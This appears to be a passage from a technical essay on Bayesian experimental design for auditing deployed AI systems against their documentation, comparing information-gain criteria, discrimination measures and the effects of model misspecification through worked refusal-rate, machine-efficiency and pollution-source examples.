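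The average error of 0.157 is measured against the method's own estimate from all 5,600 items. That estimate uses the same fitted item parameters as the shorter test, so a fault in those parameters could affect both results and go unnoticed. The error is also larger than the stopping rule would suggest, since ATLAS stopped at a standard error of 0.1 and normally distributed errors of that size would average about 0.08. The three-parameter formula may not quite fit how language models answer, or a few badly estimated models may have raised the average. Newer models are also harder to measure accurately. On ARC, a set of science questions, the error was 0.084 for a random split of models and 0.126 when Li and colleagues fitted the items to models released before May 2024 and tested later ones.

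Both systems estimate a model's ability rather than test whether it matches its documentation. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers, classes them with methods for approximating a full benchmark result at lower cost. An evaluator could use ATLAS to check a developer's reported HellaSwag accuracy if her tolerance was well above two percentage points, but she could check little else with it. ATLAS picks the items that best separated thousands of other models along a single scale, and a departure need not move a system along that scale. A deployed system that had become worse at some kinds of question and better at others could keep the same ability score, and so could one whose altered system prompt changed only what it refuses.

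## Learning a system's parameters versus learning that its documentation is wrong

The formula for expected information gain (EIG) contains an unknown, $\theta$, and a test has no EIG until the evaluator decides what $\theta$ stands for. In the refusal example it stood for whether somebody had altered the system, and in the benchmark example for how capable the system was. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2023), in *Knowing what to know*, call this unknown the "focus" of an experiment, and it is also called the *target*.

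Suppose a system is documented to refuse a certain class of harmful request 99% of the time, but the documentation has no figure for its skill at legal reasoning. That skill is then a free parameter $\theta$ in the documented model $M_0$, and the evaluator thinks it equally likely to be strong or weak. Her alternative, $M_1$, is that somebody has loosened the system prompt. Under $M_1$, the system refuses only 60% of those requests, and its legal reasoning is unchanged. She gives $M_1$ a probability of 0.1.

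She can choose between two items. Item A is a legal question with the same probabilities as the sharp benchmark item. A strong system answers it correctly with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.1, whether or not anyone has changed the system prompt. Item B is one of the harmful requests, and legal skill doesn't affect the response.

If her target is the parameter $\theta$, item A is expected to provide 0.531 bits and item B none. If her target is instead the *indicator* $m$, which equals 0 if $M_0$ holds and 1 if $M_1$ does, item A is expected to provide no information because a right answer is equally likely under both hypotheses. For item B, the overall probability of a refusal is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951, so the entropy of the response is 0.282 bits. Knowing which hypothesis was true would reduce this to an average of 0.170 bits, so item B is expected to provide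 0.282 − 0.170 = 0.112 bits about the indicator.

She might also want to learn both $\theta$ and $m$. That goal leads her to item A, even though it seems safe because it leaves nothing out.

### The chain rule

The joint gain follows from splitting one ratio into two. For a test $x$ and response $y$,

$$\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid \theta, m, x)}{p(y \mid x)} = \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid m, x)}{p(y \mid x)} + \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid \theta, m, x)}{p(y \mid m, x)}$$

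Averaging each term over the hypotheses and the responses they predict gives the *chain rule* for mutual information, written $I$:

$$I(m, \theta\,;\, y \mid x) = I(m\,;\, y \mid x) + I(\theta\,;\, y \mid m, x)$$

The joint gain is the gain about the indicator plus the gain about the parameter once the indicator is known. It is 0 + 0.531 = 0.531 for item A and 0.112 + 0 = 0.112 for item B. An evaluator who wants to maximize the joint gain therefore sends item A, as she would if she cared only about legal skill. She sends item B only if she cares about the indicator alone.

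With a single skill to measure, this delays her only slightly. A second legal question is worth 0.21 bits, and if the two answers agree, a third is worth only 0.03, so she turns to item B. But a real system has many skills. With 50 independent skills, each with its own sharp item, she would ask at least 100 skill questions under greedy selection before reaching item B. The problem also gets worse if she trusts the documentation more. If she gives $M_1$ a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, item B is worth only 0.016 bits, while the skill questions are worth as much as before.

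The available tests determine how much the choice of target matters. Kleinegesse and Gutmann (2021), in *Gradient-based Bayesian Experimental Design for Implicit Models using Mutual Information Lower Bounds*, had a program place ten measurements anywhere between −2 and 2. The measured quantity depended on the setting $d$ linearly, through the logarithm of $|d|$, or through the square root of $|d|$. The program put half the measurements at each end to estimate the slope and offset of the linear model. To find out which of the three models was right, it also put some at 0, where the logarithmic model predicts a much larger response than the others.

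When the target was the model and its parameters together, however, the program placed the measurements in about the same three clusters as it had for the model alone, even though the parameters accounted for most of the gain. The joint gain was 3.97 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while the best gain about the model alone was 0.737 nats. A likely reason is that a measurement near 0 also provides a lot of information about the slope of the logarithmic model. Items A and B have no such overlap, and legal questions and harmful requests probably wouldn't have much in practice either.

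Kleinegesse and Gutmann list a further target, the result of a future measurement. For an evaluator, that could be the system's responses to users' future prompts. This target would weight a departure in proportion to how much it changed those responses.

### Choosing experiments to tell models apart

The indicator target goes back to Box and Hill's *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models* (1967). They studied research that aims to discover the mechanism behind a phenomenon, rather than only estimate its output over a range of inputs. Theory often suggests several mechanisms, each with its own mathematical model, and Box and Hill proposed a sequential procedure for discriminating among them.

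Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, set out how it works. The experimenter would like each observation to have the highest EIG about the indicator, but this involves a difficult integral, so Box and Hill maximized an upper bound on it. For two models the bound is

$$P(M_0)\,P(M_1)\,\big[D(p_1\,\|\,p_0) + D(p_0\,\|\,p_1)\big]$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the distributions of responses that the models predict. For item B it comes to 0.09 × (1.70 + 0.66), or 0.21 bits, nearly twice the true value. Meeter and colleagues thought it strange to maximize an upper bound on the gain when a lower bound would at least guarantee something. They also noticed that with two models the prior probabilities only multiply the whole expression, so the bound, unlike the exact EIG, ranks tests in the same order whatever the experimenter believes.

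The exact quantity, the mutual information between the model indicator and the data, has since become standard. *Optimal Bayesian design for model discrimination via classification* (2018) calls it the most popular criterion for discriminating between models. *Intelligent data collection for network discrimination in material flow analysis* (2025) uses it to decide which data to collect when engineers are unsure how materials flow through an economy. The joint gain is easier to compute because the probability of a response given the model and its parameters is usually available directly. For the exact quantity, the experimenter first has to average that probability over each model's parameters, which adds another simulation inside the first.

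Borth proposed the joint target in 1975 under the name *total entropy*. Moffat, Hainy and colleagues (2019), in *Sequential Experimental Design for Predator-Prey Functional Response Experiments*, use the chain rule to compute it as the sum of a parameter gain and an indicator gain. Their experimenter chooses how many prey to offer a predator, from 1 to 300, and counts how many it eats. In simulations with four candidate models and 25 observations per run, tests chosen one after another for total entropy did better than tests fixed in advance, both at identifying the model and at estimating its parameters. An ecologist wants both, but an evaluator checking documentation may not need the parameter estimates, and in that case should leave the parameter gain out of the target.

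### Expected discriminatory information

However many tests the evaluator runs, she can't expect to learn more about a two-valued indicator than the entropy of her prior, which is at most one bit. *Bayesian forecasting with information theory* (2024) describes this entropy as the total information in principle accessible about the models. At a prior of 0.1 it is 0.469 bits, and item B is expected to supply 24% of that.

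Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, define a measure without this limit, alongside one for how far a wrong model's conclusions can be trusted. *Expected discriminatory information*, or EDI, is the KL divergence from the responses that an alternative predicts to those that the model under test predicts:

$$\mathrm{EDI}(x) = D\big(p(y \mid x, M_1)\,\|\,p(y \mid x, M_0)\big)$$

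The average number of bits by which a response shifts the odds towards $M_1$, if $M_1$ is true, doesn't depend on the prior probabilities of the two models. It depends only on their predicted responses, so the models can have entirely different parameters.

Item A has an EDI of zero, and item B has an EDI of 0.6 log₂(0.60/0.99) + 0.4 log₂(0.40/0.01), or 1.70 bits. If somebody has loosened the prompt, she should expect to need about two queries of item B to overcome her prior odds of nine to one, compared with about ten in the earlier refusal example.

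EDI has no upper limit. If the documented refusal rate were 99.99% instead of 99%, the EDI of item B would rise from 1.70 to 4.34 bits, while its EIG about the indicator would rise only from 0.112 to 0.144 bits. If the documented rate were 100%, the EDI would be infinite. A high EDI can mislead a tester when the documentation is in words, because 4.34 bits may reflect the rate she assigned to "never" more than anything the developer promised.

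The two measures can also rank tests differently. Suppose the documented system refuses another harmful request 70% of the time and the altered one refuses it 1% of the time. This request's EDI is 1.64 bits, slightly below item B's, but its EIG about the indicator is 0.149 bits, about a third higher than item B's. Most of that EIG comes from refusals, because a single refusal would cut her probability for $M_1$ from 10% to 0.2%. EIG includes the information gained by ruling out an alteration, whereas EDI measures only how fast she would catch one. An evaluator who mainly worries about missing an alteration therefore has a reason to prefer EDI.

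A third rule, from the statistician Herman Chernoff, is to assume that the currently most likely hypothesis is true and choose the experiment that separates it fastest from its rivals. Here that means reversing the order of the distributions in the KL divergence, which gives the request with the 70% refusal rate a score of 3.77 bits and item B a score of 0.66. No rule is best in every case. In one of Meeter and colleagues' simulations, where the task was to find the odd coin among three, Box and Hill's procedure needed 140 tosses on average and Chernoff's needed 201, but a small modification reduced Chernoff's average to 115.

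### The spring-mass-damper study

Catanach and Das show the conflict between the two aims in a simulated mechanical system. An engineer believes she is observing a single mass held by a spring and a damper. She doesn't know that a second mass is attached to the first by another spring and damper, and to a fixed support by a third spring and damper.

She can observe only the known mass. Her sensor weights the mass's position by $\cos d$ and its velocity by $\sin d$, and she chooses $d$ between 0 (position only) and $\pi/2$ (velocity only). The EIG measures the expected information about the known mass's position and velocity, computed from the one-mass model after the system has been running for a long time. The EDI compares the two-mass model with the one-mass model over the same long run. It grows in proportion to the number of observations, so Catanach and Das use its increase per observation.

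The engineer maximizes EIG by measuring only velocity. To detect the second mass more reliably, she has to use a sensor that mixes position and velocity, which yields less EIG. The mass is harder to detect if the hidden third spring is very stiff, because the spring then holds it nearly still, the pair of masses behaves much like a single mass, and the EDI per observation falls. Since the engineer wouldn't know the stiffness, Catanach and Das average the EDI over a range of values.

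They call their sensor "admittedly arbitrary", and a simulation of one small system is weak evidence of how severe the trade-off usually is. The study also measures EIG about the state of the known mass, which corresponds to a parameter target. It therefore shows that a sensor chosen to learn about quantities within a model can be a poor one for testing the model. It doesn't show that EIG about an indicator would have led to the same choice. An engineer who had listed both models and targeted the indicator might also have picked a mixed sensor, though either way she would first have had to think of the second mass.

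### A departure that no hypothesis predicts

Item C is a harmless everyday question. $M_0$ and $M_1$ both predict that the system will stay on topic with probability 0.99. Suppose the deployed system actually brings up an unrelated subject half the time. Something like this happened in May 2025, when Grok made remarks about South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. An evaluator at the time whose only alternative hypothesis was weaker refusals would have seen no reason to test anything other than refusals.

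| Item | Prediction of $M_0$ | Prediction of $M_1$ | EIG about $\theta$ | EIG about $m$ | Joint EIG | EDI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Correct: 0.90 if strong, 0.10 if weak | Same | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |
| B | Refuses: 0.99 | Refuses: 0.60 | 0 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 1.70 |
| C | On topic: 0.99 | On topic: 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every criterion in the table gives item C a value of zero, so she will never choose it while any other test has a positive value. Yet item C is the best test of the three, because the KL divergence from the deployed system's real responses to the documented ones is 2.33 bits per query, more than item B would provide even if $M_1$ were true.

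Here the documentation is wrong about the system, and her assumed model is also misspecified, because neither $M_0$ nor $M_1$ fits, whether the system is strong or weak at law. *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* derives three criteria, one for each choice of target, and says that all three assume a correct set of hypotheses, "which may prove to be their main weakness".

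Sending item C anyway wouldn't be enough to reveal the problem, because Bayes' rule compares $M_0$ with $M_1$, and both give every response to item C the same probability. If the system went off topic in five conversations out of ten, her probability for $M_1$ would still be exactly 0.1. She would notice the problem only by calculating the probability of that result under $M_0$ alone, which is about 2 in 100 million.

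### A broader alternative

She could replace $M_1$ with a vaguer hypothesis, that the system has changed in some way she can't specify. For example, she could assume that for each kind of prompt the rate of the documented behaviour is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Under this hypothesis, a single response has a 1/2 probability of showing the documented behaviour, and the expected information gain from item C about the indicator becomes 0.151 bits.

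Item B now has an expected information gain of 0.151 bits as well, and so does every other prompt for which the documentation predicts one verdict with 99% confidence. The criterion sensibly favors the prompts where the documentation's predictions are most confident, but it gives her no way to choose among the thousands of such prompts. For a prompt that $M_0$ predicts the system will refuse half the time, the expected gain from one response is zero. Two responses to the same prompt have an expected gain of 0.007 bits, because the alternative predicts that they will match two times in three.

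A vague alternative also gains support slowly when it is true. Suppose the deployed system refuses item B's class of request 90% of the time instead of the documented 99%. The vague hypothesis covers this case, but it initially spreads its probability over every other rate too. On average, the first response shifts the odds by 0.32 bits towards $M_0$, which is false. The evidence starts to count against $M_0$ only after more responses have narrowed down the rate, and it eventually accumulates at 0.21 bits per query.

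Sloman and colleagues explain that when a model has unknown parameters, its predictions are averaged over its prior, so they depend on that prior and change as data come in. In their simulations, a prior that didn't match the population could make the analysis favour the wrong model, and choosing tests by EIG about the indicator made this worse. When the target was a parameter, choosing tests by EIG still beat the other methods they tried, despite the wrong prior. An evaluator who switches from parameters to the indicator is therefore asking the right question, but her method is more sensitive to her assumptions.

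A tester can also target the model discrepancy itself, as in *Active Learning of Model Discrepancy with Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025), or choose prompts that are sensitive to any kind of change.

### A catch-all hypothesis

A *catch-all* is the hypothesis that none of the others is true. The evaluator can give it a probability of, say, 0.05 to acknowledge that her list may be incomplete. But calculating expected information gain requires the probability of each response under each hypothesis, and "something else" doesn't specify these probabilities, so she has to make them up.

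If a judge has sorted the responses into two verdicts, the tester can use a catch-all hypothesis that gives each verdict a probability of one half, which for a single response is the same as the vague alternative. Equal probabilities don't work for raw text. If a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a uniform catch-all gives any particular response of 100 tokens a probability of $10^{-500}$. Almost any readable answer, even an irrelevant one about South Africa, would be far more probable under $M_0$ and would count as evidence for the documentation. A catch-all is useful only if the tester has already decided which features of a response to look at, and she may not have thought of the feature that changed.

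### A reserved share of random tests

The evaluator could also use part of her budget on prompts chosen without regard to EIG. Suppose she draws 100 prompts at random from ordinary use and checks the responses against $M_0$ alone. If $M_0$ gives each response a 1% chance of going off topic, she should expect one such response. If the fault affects 10% of prompts and derails half the responses to them, she should expect about six, and under $M_0$ the chance of six or more is roughly 1 in 2,000. If it affects only 1% of prompts, she should expect 1.5, which is too close to one for her to tell the difference. Random tests therefore catch common departures but miss rare ones, and even a common departure goes unnoticed unless the person or judge reviewing the responses is looking for that kind of oddity.

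She could spread the prompts out evenly instead of drawing them at random. *Model-based Design for GPs*, a textbook chapter on choosing inputs for flexible statistical models called Gaussian processes, recommends such space-filling designs when little is known beforehand, and adds that designs computed from a model are "not better by default". Spreading prompts evenly is harder than spreading numbers, though, because she needs a measure of how different two prompts are.

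Choosing some tests at random is less efficient if the evaluator's hypotheses were right all along. Meeter and colleagues measured the difference in a search for an odd coin that lands heads 45% of the time among others that land heads 50% of the time. With 3 coins, choosing each toss by design took 1,518 tosses on average, and tossing coins at random took 2,695. With 12 coins, the averages were 6,060 and 24,206. Random testing thus went from needing less than twice as many tosses to needing about four times as many, and an evaluator has far more than 12 kinds of prompt to choose from. But random tosses always found the right coin eventually, and in every run the truth was one of the listed hypotheses. Reserving a fifth of her tests for random choice would still leave four fifths to choose by design, which is a modest sacrifice for an evaluator who doubts that her list is complete.

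## How a wrong assumed model distorts the choice of tests

An evaluator who chooses tests by expected information gain (EIG) simulates responses from her assumed model to rank the tests, then uses the same model to interpret the system's actual response. If none of her hypotheses matches the system, she may run the wrong tests and draw the wrong conclusions from them. Catanach and Das consider Bayesian optimal design especially vulnerable to misspecification for this reason. They warn that an experimenter can end up repeating similar tests and collecting poor data.

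### Where beliefs settle when every hypothesis is wrong

Each response shifts the odds between two hypotheses by the logarithm of the ratio of their likelihoods. Let $p^*$ be the distribution of the system's real responses to a test $x$, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the distributions that two hypotheses predict. The average shift towards the first hypothesis is then

$$D(p^*\,\|\,p_2) - D(p^*\,\|\,p_1)$$

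so the odds move towards whichever hypothesis is closer to reality in KL divergence. After many tests, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest average divergence,

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_x q(x)\, D\big(p^*(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid \theta, x)\big)$$

where $q(x)$ is the share of her tests that she spent on $x$. The basic result dates from a 1966 paper by Berk.

If one of the hypotheses is true, its divergence is zero for every test, so the shares $q(x)$ don't affect where her beliefs settle. If all of them are false, different tests favour different hypotheses, so where her beliefs settle depends on the mix of tests. Suppose a system refuses 99% of harmful requests about weapons and 60% of those about fraud, but the evaluator assumes a single refusal rate for both. Her posterior settles on 99% if she asks only about weapons, 60% if she asks only about fraud,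 and 79.5% if she splits her queries evenly. The 79.5% figure is wrong for both topics, but further queries in that mix make her more confident in it.

Physicists run into the same problem. *Real-world application of discrepancy model*, a tutorial, uses simulated data to infer two properties of colliding heavy nuclei whose true values are known. With one kind of measurement, three analyses gave answers consistent with the true values. When two measurements of how the particles flow were added, the analysis that made no allowance for errors in the theory gave a wrong estimate with high confidence, at the edge of its prior range.

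### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, used a deliberately simple example. A machine turns effort $x$ into work $y$. An engineer assumes that work is proportional to effort, $y = \theta x$ plus noise, and wants to know the efficiency $\theta$. Because of friction, the machine really follows

$$y = \frac{\theta x}{1 + x/20} + \text{noise}, \qquad \theta = 0.65$$

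When effort is very low, friction hardly matters, and the ratio of work to effort approaches 0.65. The efficiency therefore has a true value even though the engineer's formula is wrong.

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) gives the value that an experimenter's estimate would approach with unlimited data. This value is 0.605 if she spreads her measurements evenly between efforts of 0.1 and 2, 0.565 between 0.1 and 4, and 0.529 between 2 and 6. With 91 measurements between 2 and 6, O'Hagan's estimate was 0.528 with a standard deviation of 0.007, so the true value was about 17 standard deviations away.

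O'Hagan spaced the measurements evenly. An engineer who chose them by EIG would always pick the largest effort available, because she assumes the earlier linear model with Gaussian noise. Suppose that her prior for $\theta$ has standard deviation $\tau = 0.25$, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma = 0.25$ (close to what O'Hagan's error bars imply), and the machine accepts efforts up to 4. A measurement at $x = 1$ has an EIG of 0.5 bits and one at $x = 4$ has 2.04 bits, so she measures at 4. Her posterior becomes her new prior, but 4 still has the highest EIG whatever the result, so she measures there again. After 100 measurements, her estimate is about 0.542 (0.65/1.2), with a standard deviation of 0.006. The true value is again about 17 standard deviations away.

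Her data would give her no reason to doubt that the machine is proportional, because repeating a test at one setting cannot reveal a curve. The work averages 2.17, which is what a proportional machine with an efficiency of 0.542 would produce at that effort, and the scatter matches the noise she assumed.

To detect the curve, she would have to measure at a different effort. The straight line from the origin through her data differs from the true curve by at most 0.099, at an effort of 1.9. With noise of 0.25, she would need nearly 60 measurements at that effort for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. She would not choose any of them by EIG, because a measurement at 1.9 now has an EIG of 0.0016 bits, while another at 4 has 0.0072 bits.

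An engineer who knew the correct formula would also measure at 4, because her EIG would contain $x/(1 + x/20)$ instead of $x$, and both increase with $x$. But she would interpret the same average of 2.17 as an efficiency of 0.65. In this example, then, the wrong formula ranks the tests correctly but leads to a wrong interpretation of the result. If every test is run at one setting, the data won't reveal the mistake.

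An effort of 4 is a poor choice, though, for an engineer who insists on the straight line. Lower efforts give less biased but noisier estimates, so the best effort depends on how many measurements she can take. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in $\theta$, ignoring her prior, when she takes every measurement at the same effort.

| Measurements | Best effort | Error at the best effort | Error at an effort of 4 |
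| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.1 | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 0.058 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.039 | 0.109 |

Using the wrong formula does a tester almost no harm if she takes a single measurement. The harm grows with the number of measurements, because taking more reduces the noise but not the bias.

### Errors that change the ranking and errors that don't

Several other mistakes also leave the ranking of the machine's settings unchanged. Larger efforts would still have a higher EIG if the engineer were wrong about the likely efficiency, about how uncertain she is, or about the amount of noise, provided the noise is the same at every setting. A fixed measurement error, such as a gauge that reads 0.3 too high, biases her estimate but doesn't change even the EIG values, because adding a constant to a response doesn't alter how much it depends on $\theta$.

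A mistake about how the noise varies from test to test is more serious. Suppose the standard deviation of the noise is 0.25 at an effort of 1 but grows with the square of the effort, reaching 4 at an effort of 4. The true EIG is then 0.5 bits at 1 but only 0.04 bits at 4. An engineer who assumes constant noise computes 2.04 bits at 4 and picks the worse setting. This mistake is easy to make with language models, because their randomness varies from prompt to prompt. An evaluator's ranking is also wrong when all her hypotheses make the same prediction for a prompt and the system does something else, as with the everyday question that she never sent because its EIG was zero.

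### Adding a discrepancy term

Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a remedy in 2001 that engineers still use widely. Schenk and Romero (2026), in *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models*, review it and supply software for it. It gives the model's error a term of its own:

$$\text{observation} = \text{model}(x, \theta) + \delta(x) + \text{noise}$$

The discrepancy $\delta(x)$ is an unknown function of the test setting. Kennedy and O'Hagan modelled it as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves, centred on zero.

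$\theta$ and $\delta$ can compensate for each other. For any value of $\theta$, there is a curve $\delta$ that makes the sum match reality exactly. In the simple machine, an efficiency of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.43 at an effort of 4 predicts the same work there as an efficiency of 0.542 with no discrepancy. With unlimited data between 0 and 4, the engineer would know the true curve over that range, but she still couldn't tell how much of it to attribute to $\theta$. Statisticians call such a parameter *unidentifiable*.

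O'Hagan reports that adding the discrepancy term to the model of the simple machine made the posterior for $\theta$ much wider. The posterior no longer got worse with more data, but it still missed the true value. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, inside the range of the data, were good and improved with more data. More data didn't help predictions at an effort of 6, well outside that range.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then built into the Gaussian process some of what an engineer would know about friction. They required the discrepancy to be zero and flat at zero effort, and to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. They recovered the true efficiency only when they included realistic prior knowledge of this kind.

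A condition on the discrepancy can make $\theta$ identifiable and still lead to a wrong estimate. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, separate the error that remains at the true parameter value from the error due to using a wrong value. They prove that the data determine a single parameter once the analyst fixes the average of the remaining error in advance, and they suggest zero as a default. For the simple machine, assuming an average of zero over efforts from 0 to 4 gives an efficiency of 0.575. The real average is −0.15, and the engineer would have to know this to get the right efficiency. Li and Xiong also let the analyst impose the condition only where she trusts the model more. Requiring an average of zero between 0 and 1 gives 0.629, which is much closer to the true value because friction matters less there. *Bayesian model-data comparison incorporating theoretical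 uncertainties* (2025) uses similar knowledge of where a theory is reliable, for a falling ball and for collisions of heavy nuclei.

An evaluator who uses a language model as judge faces the same ambiguity, because fewer refusals than expected may come from the system or from the judge's errors. The evaluator can measure those errors directly by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels.

### Choosing tests under one model and analysing them under another

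The engineer can also allow for discrepancy when she chooses her tests. In an MIT master's thesis, *Optimal Bayesian experimental design in the presence of model error*, Feng (2015) added discrepancy terms to "relax" the model before computing EIG. Feng then tried the resulting designs on data simulated from models that were not included in the calculation.

The simple machine shows how this changes the choice of tests. Suppose the engineer suspects an error that grows with the square of the effort and gives it a standard deviation of $s x^2$. If she plans $n$ measurements at the same effort, the noise averages out but the discrepancy doesn't, because it is the same every time. The EIG becomes

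$$\mathrm{EIG}_n(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{x^2\tau^2}{\sigma^2/n + s^2x^4}\right)$$

which is highest at $x = \sqrt{\sigma/(s\sqrt{n})}$. With $s = 0.03$, close to the machine's real error, the best effort is 2.9 for one measurement, 1.4 for 20 and 0.9 for 100. These are almost the same as the efforts with the smallest real error in the table above. But if she guesses a discrepancy ten times too small, she goes back to measuring at 4 for budgets of 1 or 20. The correction is only as good as her idea of how wrong the model might be.

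Overstall and McGree (2019), in *Bayesian decision-theoretic design of experiments under an alternative model*, work out the general case. The experimenter uses a *designer model* to simulate responses when choosing the experiment, and a simpler *fitted model* to analyse the real responses. If the two models are the same, ranking designs by how narrow the posterior will be gives the same order as ranking them by how close the posterior will be to the truth. If the models differ, only the second measure penalizes bias.

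In one of Overstall and McGree's examples, an experimenter has 16 runs to study three variables and will fit a polynomial with ten coefficients. If she assumes the polynomial is correct, her best design uses 16 different combinations of settings. Their designer model instead lets every combination have its own average response. The best design under this model has ten combinations and uses the other six runs for repeats, which measure the noise without relying on the polynomial. This design is still 85% efficient by the usual criterion, whereas the 16-combination design is 7% efficient by theirs.

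The 7% comes from a pessimistic designer model, in which the average response to a combination tried once varies four times as much as the noise. If it varied only as much as the noise, the formula would put the usual design's efficiency at up to 59%. The design with repeats protects an analyst from a wrong polynomial, but it can also make the error harder to find. The polynomial's ten coefficients can fit the design's ten averages exactly, so the polynomial will always appear to fit.

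In the other main example, the misspecification mattered much less. The experimenter takes 20 measurements of how the speed of a chemical reaction depends on concentration, and the designer model adds a Kennedy–O'Hagan discrepancy. To minimize the error in her estimates, she should spread the concentrations out somewhat more than she would if she ignored the discrepancy, but the design that ignored it was still 86% efficient. If she cares only about the width of the posterior, then under a large-sample approximation the discrepancy multiplies every design's expected loss by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking.

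### Simulations of adaptive testing

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) compared tests chosen by EIG with tests drawn at random. In the first simulations, the response was a quadratic function of a setting from 0 to 100, plus noise. The analyst assumed a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic, and ran 100 tests. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times and scored the fitted model by the probability it gave to new responses at random settings.

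When the analyst assumed a quadratic or a cubic, EIG reached a good fit faster than random testing, and the two methods ended up with the same score. When she assumed a straight line, EIG ended up worse than random testing. The cubic result is encouraging for an evaluator because the cubic's unnecessary flexibility did no lasting harm.

The straight line did badly because of where EIG places the tests. Tests at the two ends of the range are the most informative for estimating a line. But a line through both ends of a quadratic curve misses the middle, and its average squared error over the whole range is six times that of the best-fitting line. In these linear problems the choice of tests doesn't depend on the responses, so the analyst tests the same settings however curved the truth is. The bias was still larger in runs where the truth was further from any straight line. Sloman and colleagues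 saw the same pattern when they restricted the settings in other ways. The harm came from using a wrong model on an unrepresentative set of tests, and EIG is one way to get such a set.

They also had the analyst assume a noise standard deviation of 1,000 when the real one was 100. EIG's disadvantage disappeared, even when they kept the tests chosen under the smaller noise and changed only the analysis, so better tests were not the reason. Part of the improvement probably comes from the scoring. Under a model with ten times as much noise, a given squared error counts a hundredth as much, so the fitted line could be just as wrong as before. In the simple machine, assuming more noise widens the engineer's error bars, but her estimate still heads for 0.542, and she still becomes falsely confident, only later.

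Their last simulations involved choices between gambles, where the next test does depend on earlier responses. The analyst chose from 200 gambles, each with one possible gain and one possible loss, and a simulated person accepted or declined each one. She assumed that people follow expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice. When the simulated people did, EIG found the best parameters faster than random testing and did no harm. When they instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better, EIG led to systematically worse predictions than random testing. Worse misspecification again tended to produce more bias, though less reliably than in the curve simulations.

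Sloman and colleagues recommend testing the assumed model for misspecification, allowing for more noise, or adding exploratory tests. All their evidence comes from simulations, and they leave open how far it extends to other models. The evidence suggests that an evaluator should worry about choosing tests by EIG when her hypotheses are rigid, her tests cluster in one region, and she wants to draw conclusions about prompts outside that region.

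### An evaluator who keeps sending one type of prompt

Suppose the documentation reports that a system answers 80% of some class of questions correctly and that its accuracy falls by half a percentage point for every thousand tokens of irrelevant text in the prompt, up to 40,000 tokens. The evaluator wants to check that rate. She assumes that the loss is proportional to length, so her EIG is highest for the longest prompts, and she sends only those. The deployed system answers 60% correctly at that length, so she estimates a loss of 0.5 points per thousand tokens, as documented, and more of these queries give the same estimate.

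The real loss might nevertheless be steep at first and then level off, following $x/(1 + x/40)$ percentage points for $x$ thousand tokens. This gives the same 20 points at 40,000 tokens. At 20,000, however, the system loses 13.3 points instead of the documented 10, which is a departure if her tolerance is three points. She misses it because the loss rises in a straight line under every hypothesis in her assumed model, as it does in the documentation.

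A good fit is evidence about the prompts she sent, but little evidence about others. Li, Zhang and Tuo (2026), in *Statistical Validation of Computer Models*, propose a test of whether a computer model agrees with reality over its whole range of inputs. Their guarantees require that every part of the range has some chance of appearing in the data. Even then, they say, passing the test means only that the available data revealed no discrepancy. They also test regions separately, because a model can be accurate overall and fail in one region, and they advise choosing the regions before looking at the data.

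The evaluator therefore needs to send some prompts of intermediate length, even though their EIG is lower. At 20,000 tokens, she needs about 1,500 queries for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the documented accuracy of 70% and the real 66.7%. If she has 3,000 queries and moves half of them from the longest prompts to that length, the error bar on her estimated loss per thousand tokens widens by about 25%.

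## Evidence from engineering: locating a pollution source with an incorrect model

An experimenter who suspects that her model is wrong can try to correct it while still collecting data. Engineers have studied this in simulations, where they know the right answer and can check how close each method gets. A common test problem is to find the source of a pollutant from a few measurements of its concentration.

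Yang, Dong and Wu (2026), in *Bayesian Experimental Design for Model Discrepancy Calibration*, used this problem to compare two ways of scoring a measurement. The usual score, expected information gain (EIG), is based on KL divergence, and the alternative uses Wasserstein distance instead. KL divergence usually did better when the engineer's model was right, and Wasserstein distance when it was wrong. The second result seems to depend on a flaw in Wasserstein distance, though, so it is a weak basis for a general rule.

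### The plume problem

A source releases a contaminant into a fluid. The contaminant spreads out by diffusion, and a current carries it along (convection). The concentration $u$ at position $\mathbf{z}$ and time $t$ follows

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = D\,\nabla^2 u - \mathbf{v}(t)\cdot\nabla u + S(\mathbf{z})$$

where $D = 1$ is the rate of diffusion, $\mathbf{v}$ is the current, which speeds up over time, and $S$ is the source, a bell-shaped peak with a width of 0.05 and a strength of 2. The engineer doesn't know where the source is. Her prior makes every position in a square with sides of length 1 equally likely. At each of six stages she picks one point in the square, measures the concentration there with a random error of standard deviation 0.05, and updates her beliefs. In three of the five cases the source was at (0.3, 0.4).

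Yang and colleagues made the model wrong by having the engineer assume a source strength of 3. The misspecification is mild, since only one number in her equation is wrong, but it misleads her badly at first. If she measures right at the source, the reading is lower than a source of strength 3 would produce there, so she infers that the source is some distance away. Her posterior then forms a ring around the true position, with almost no probability at the position itself.

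### Wasserstein distance and its false reward

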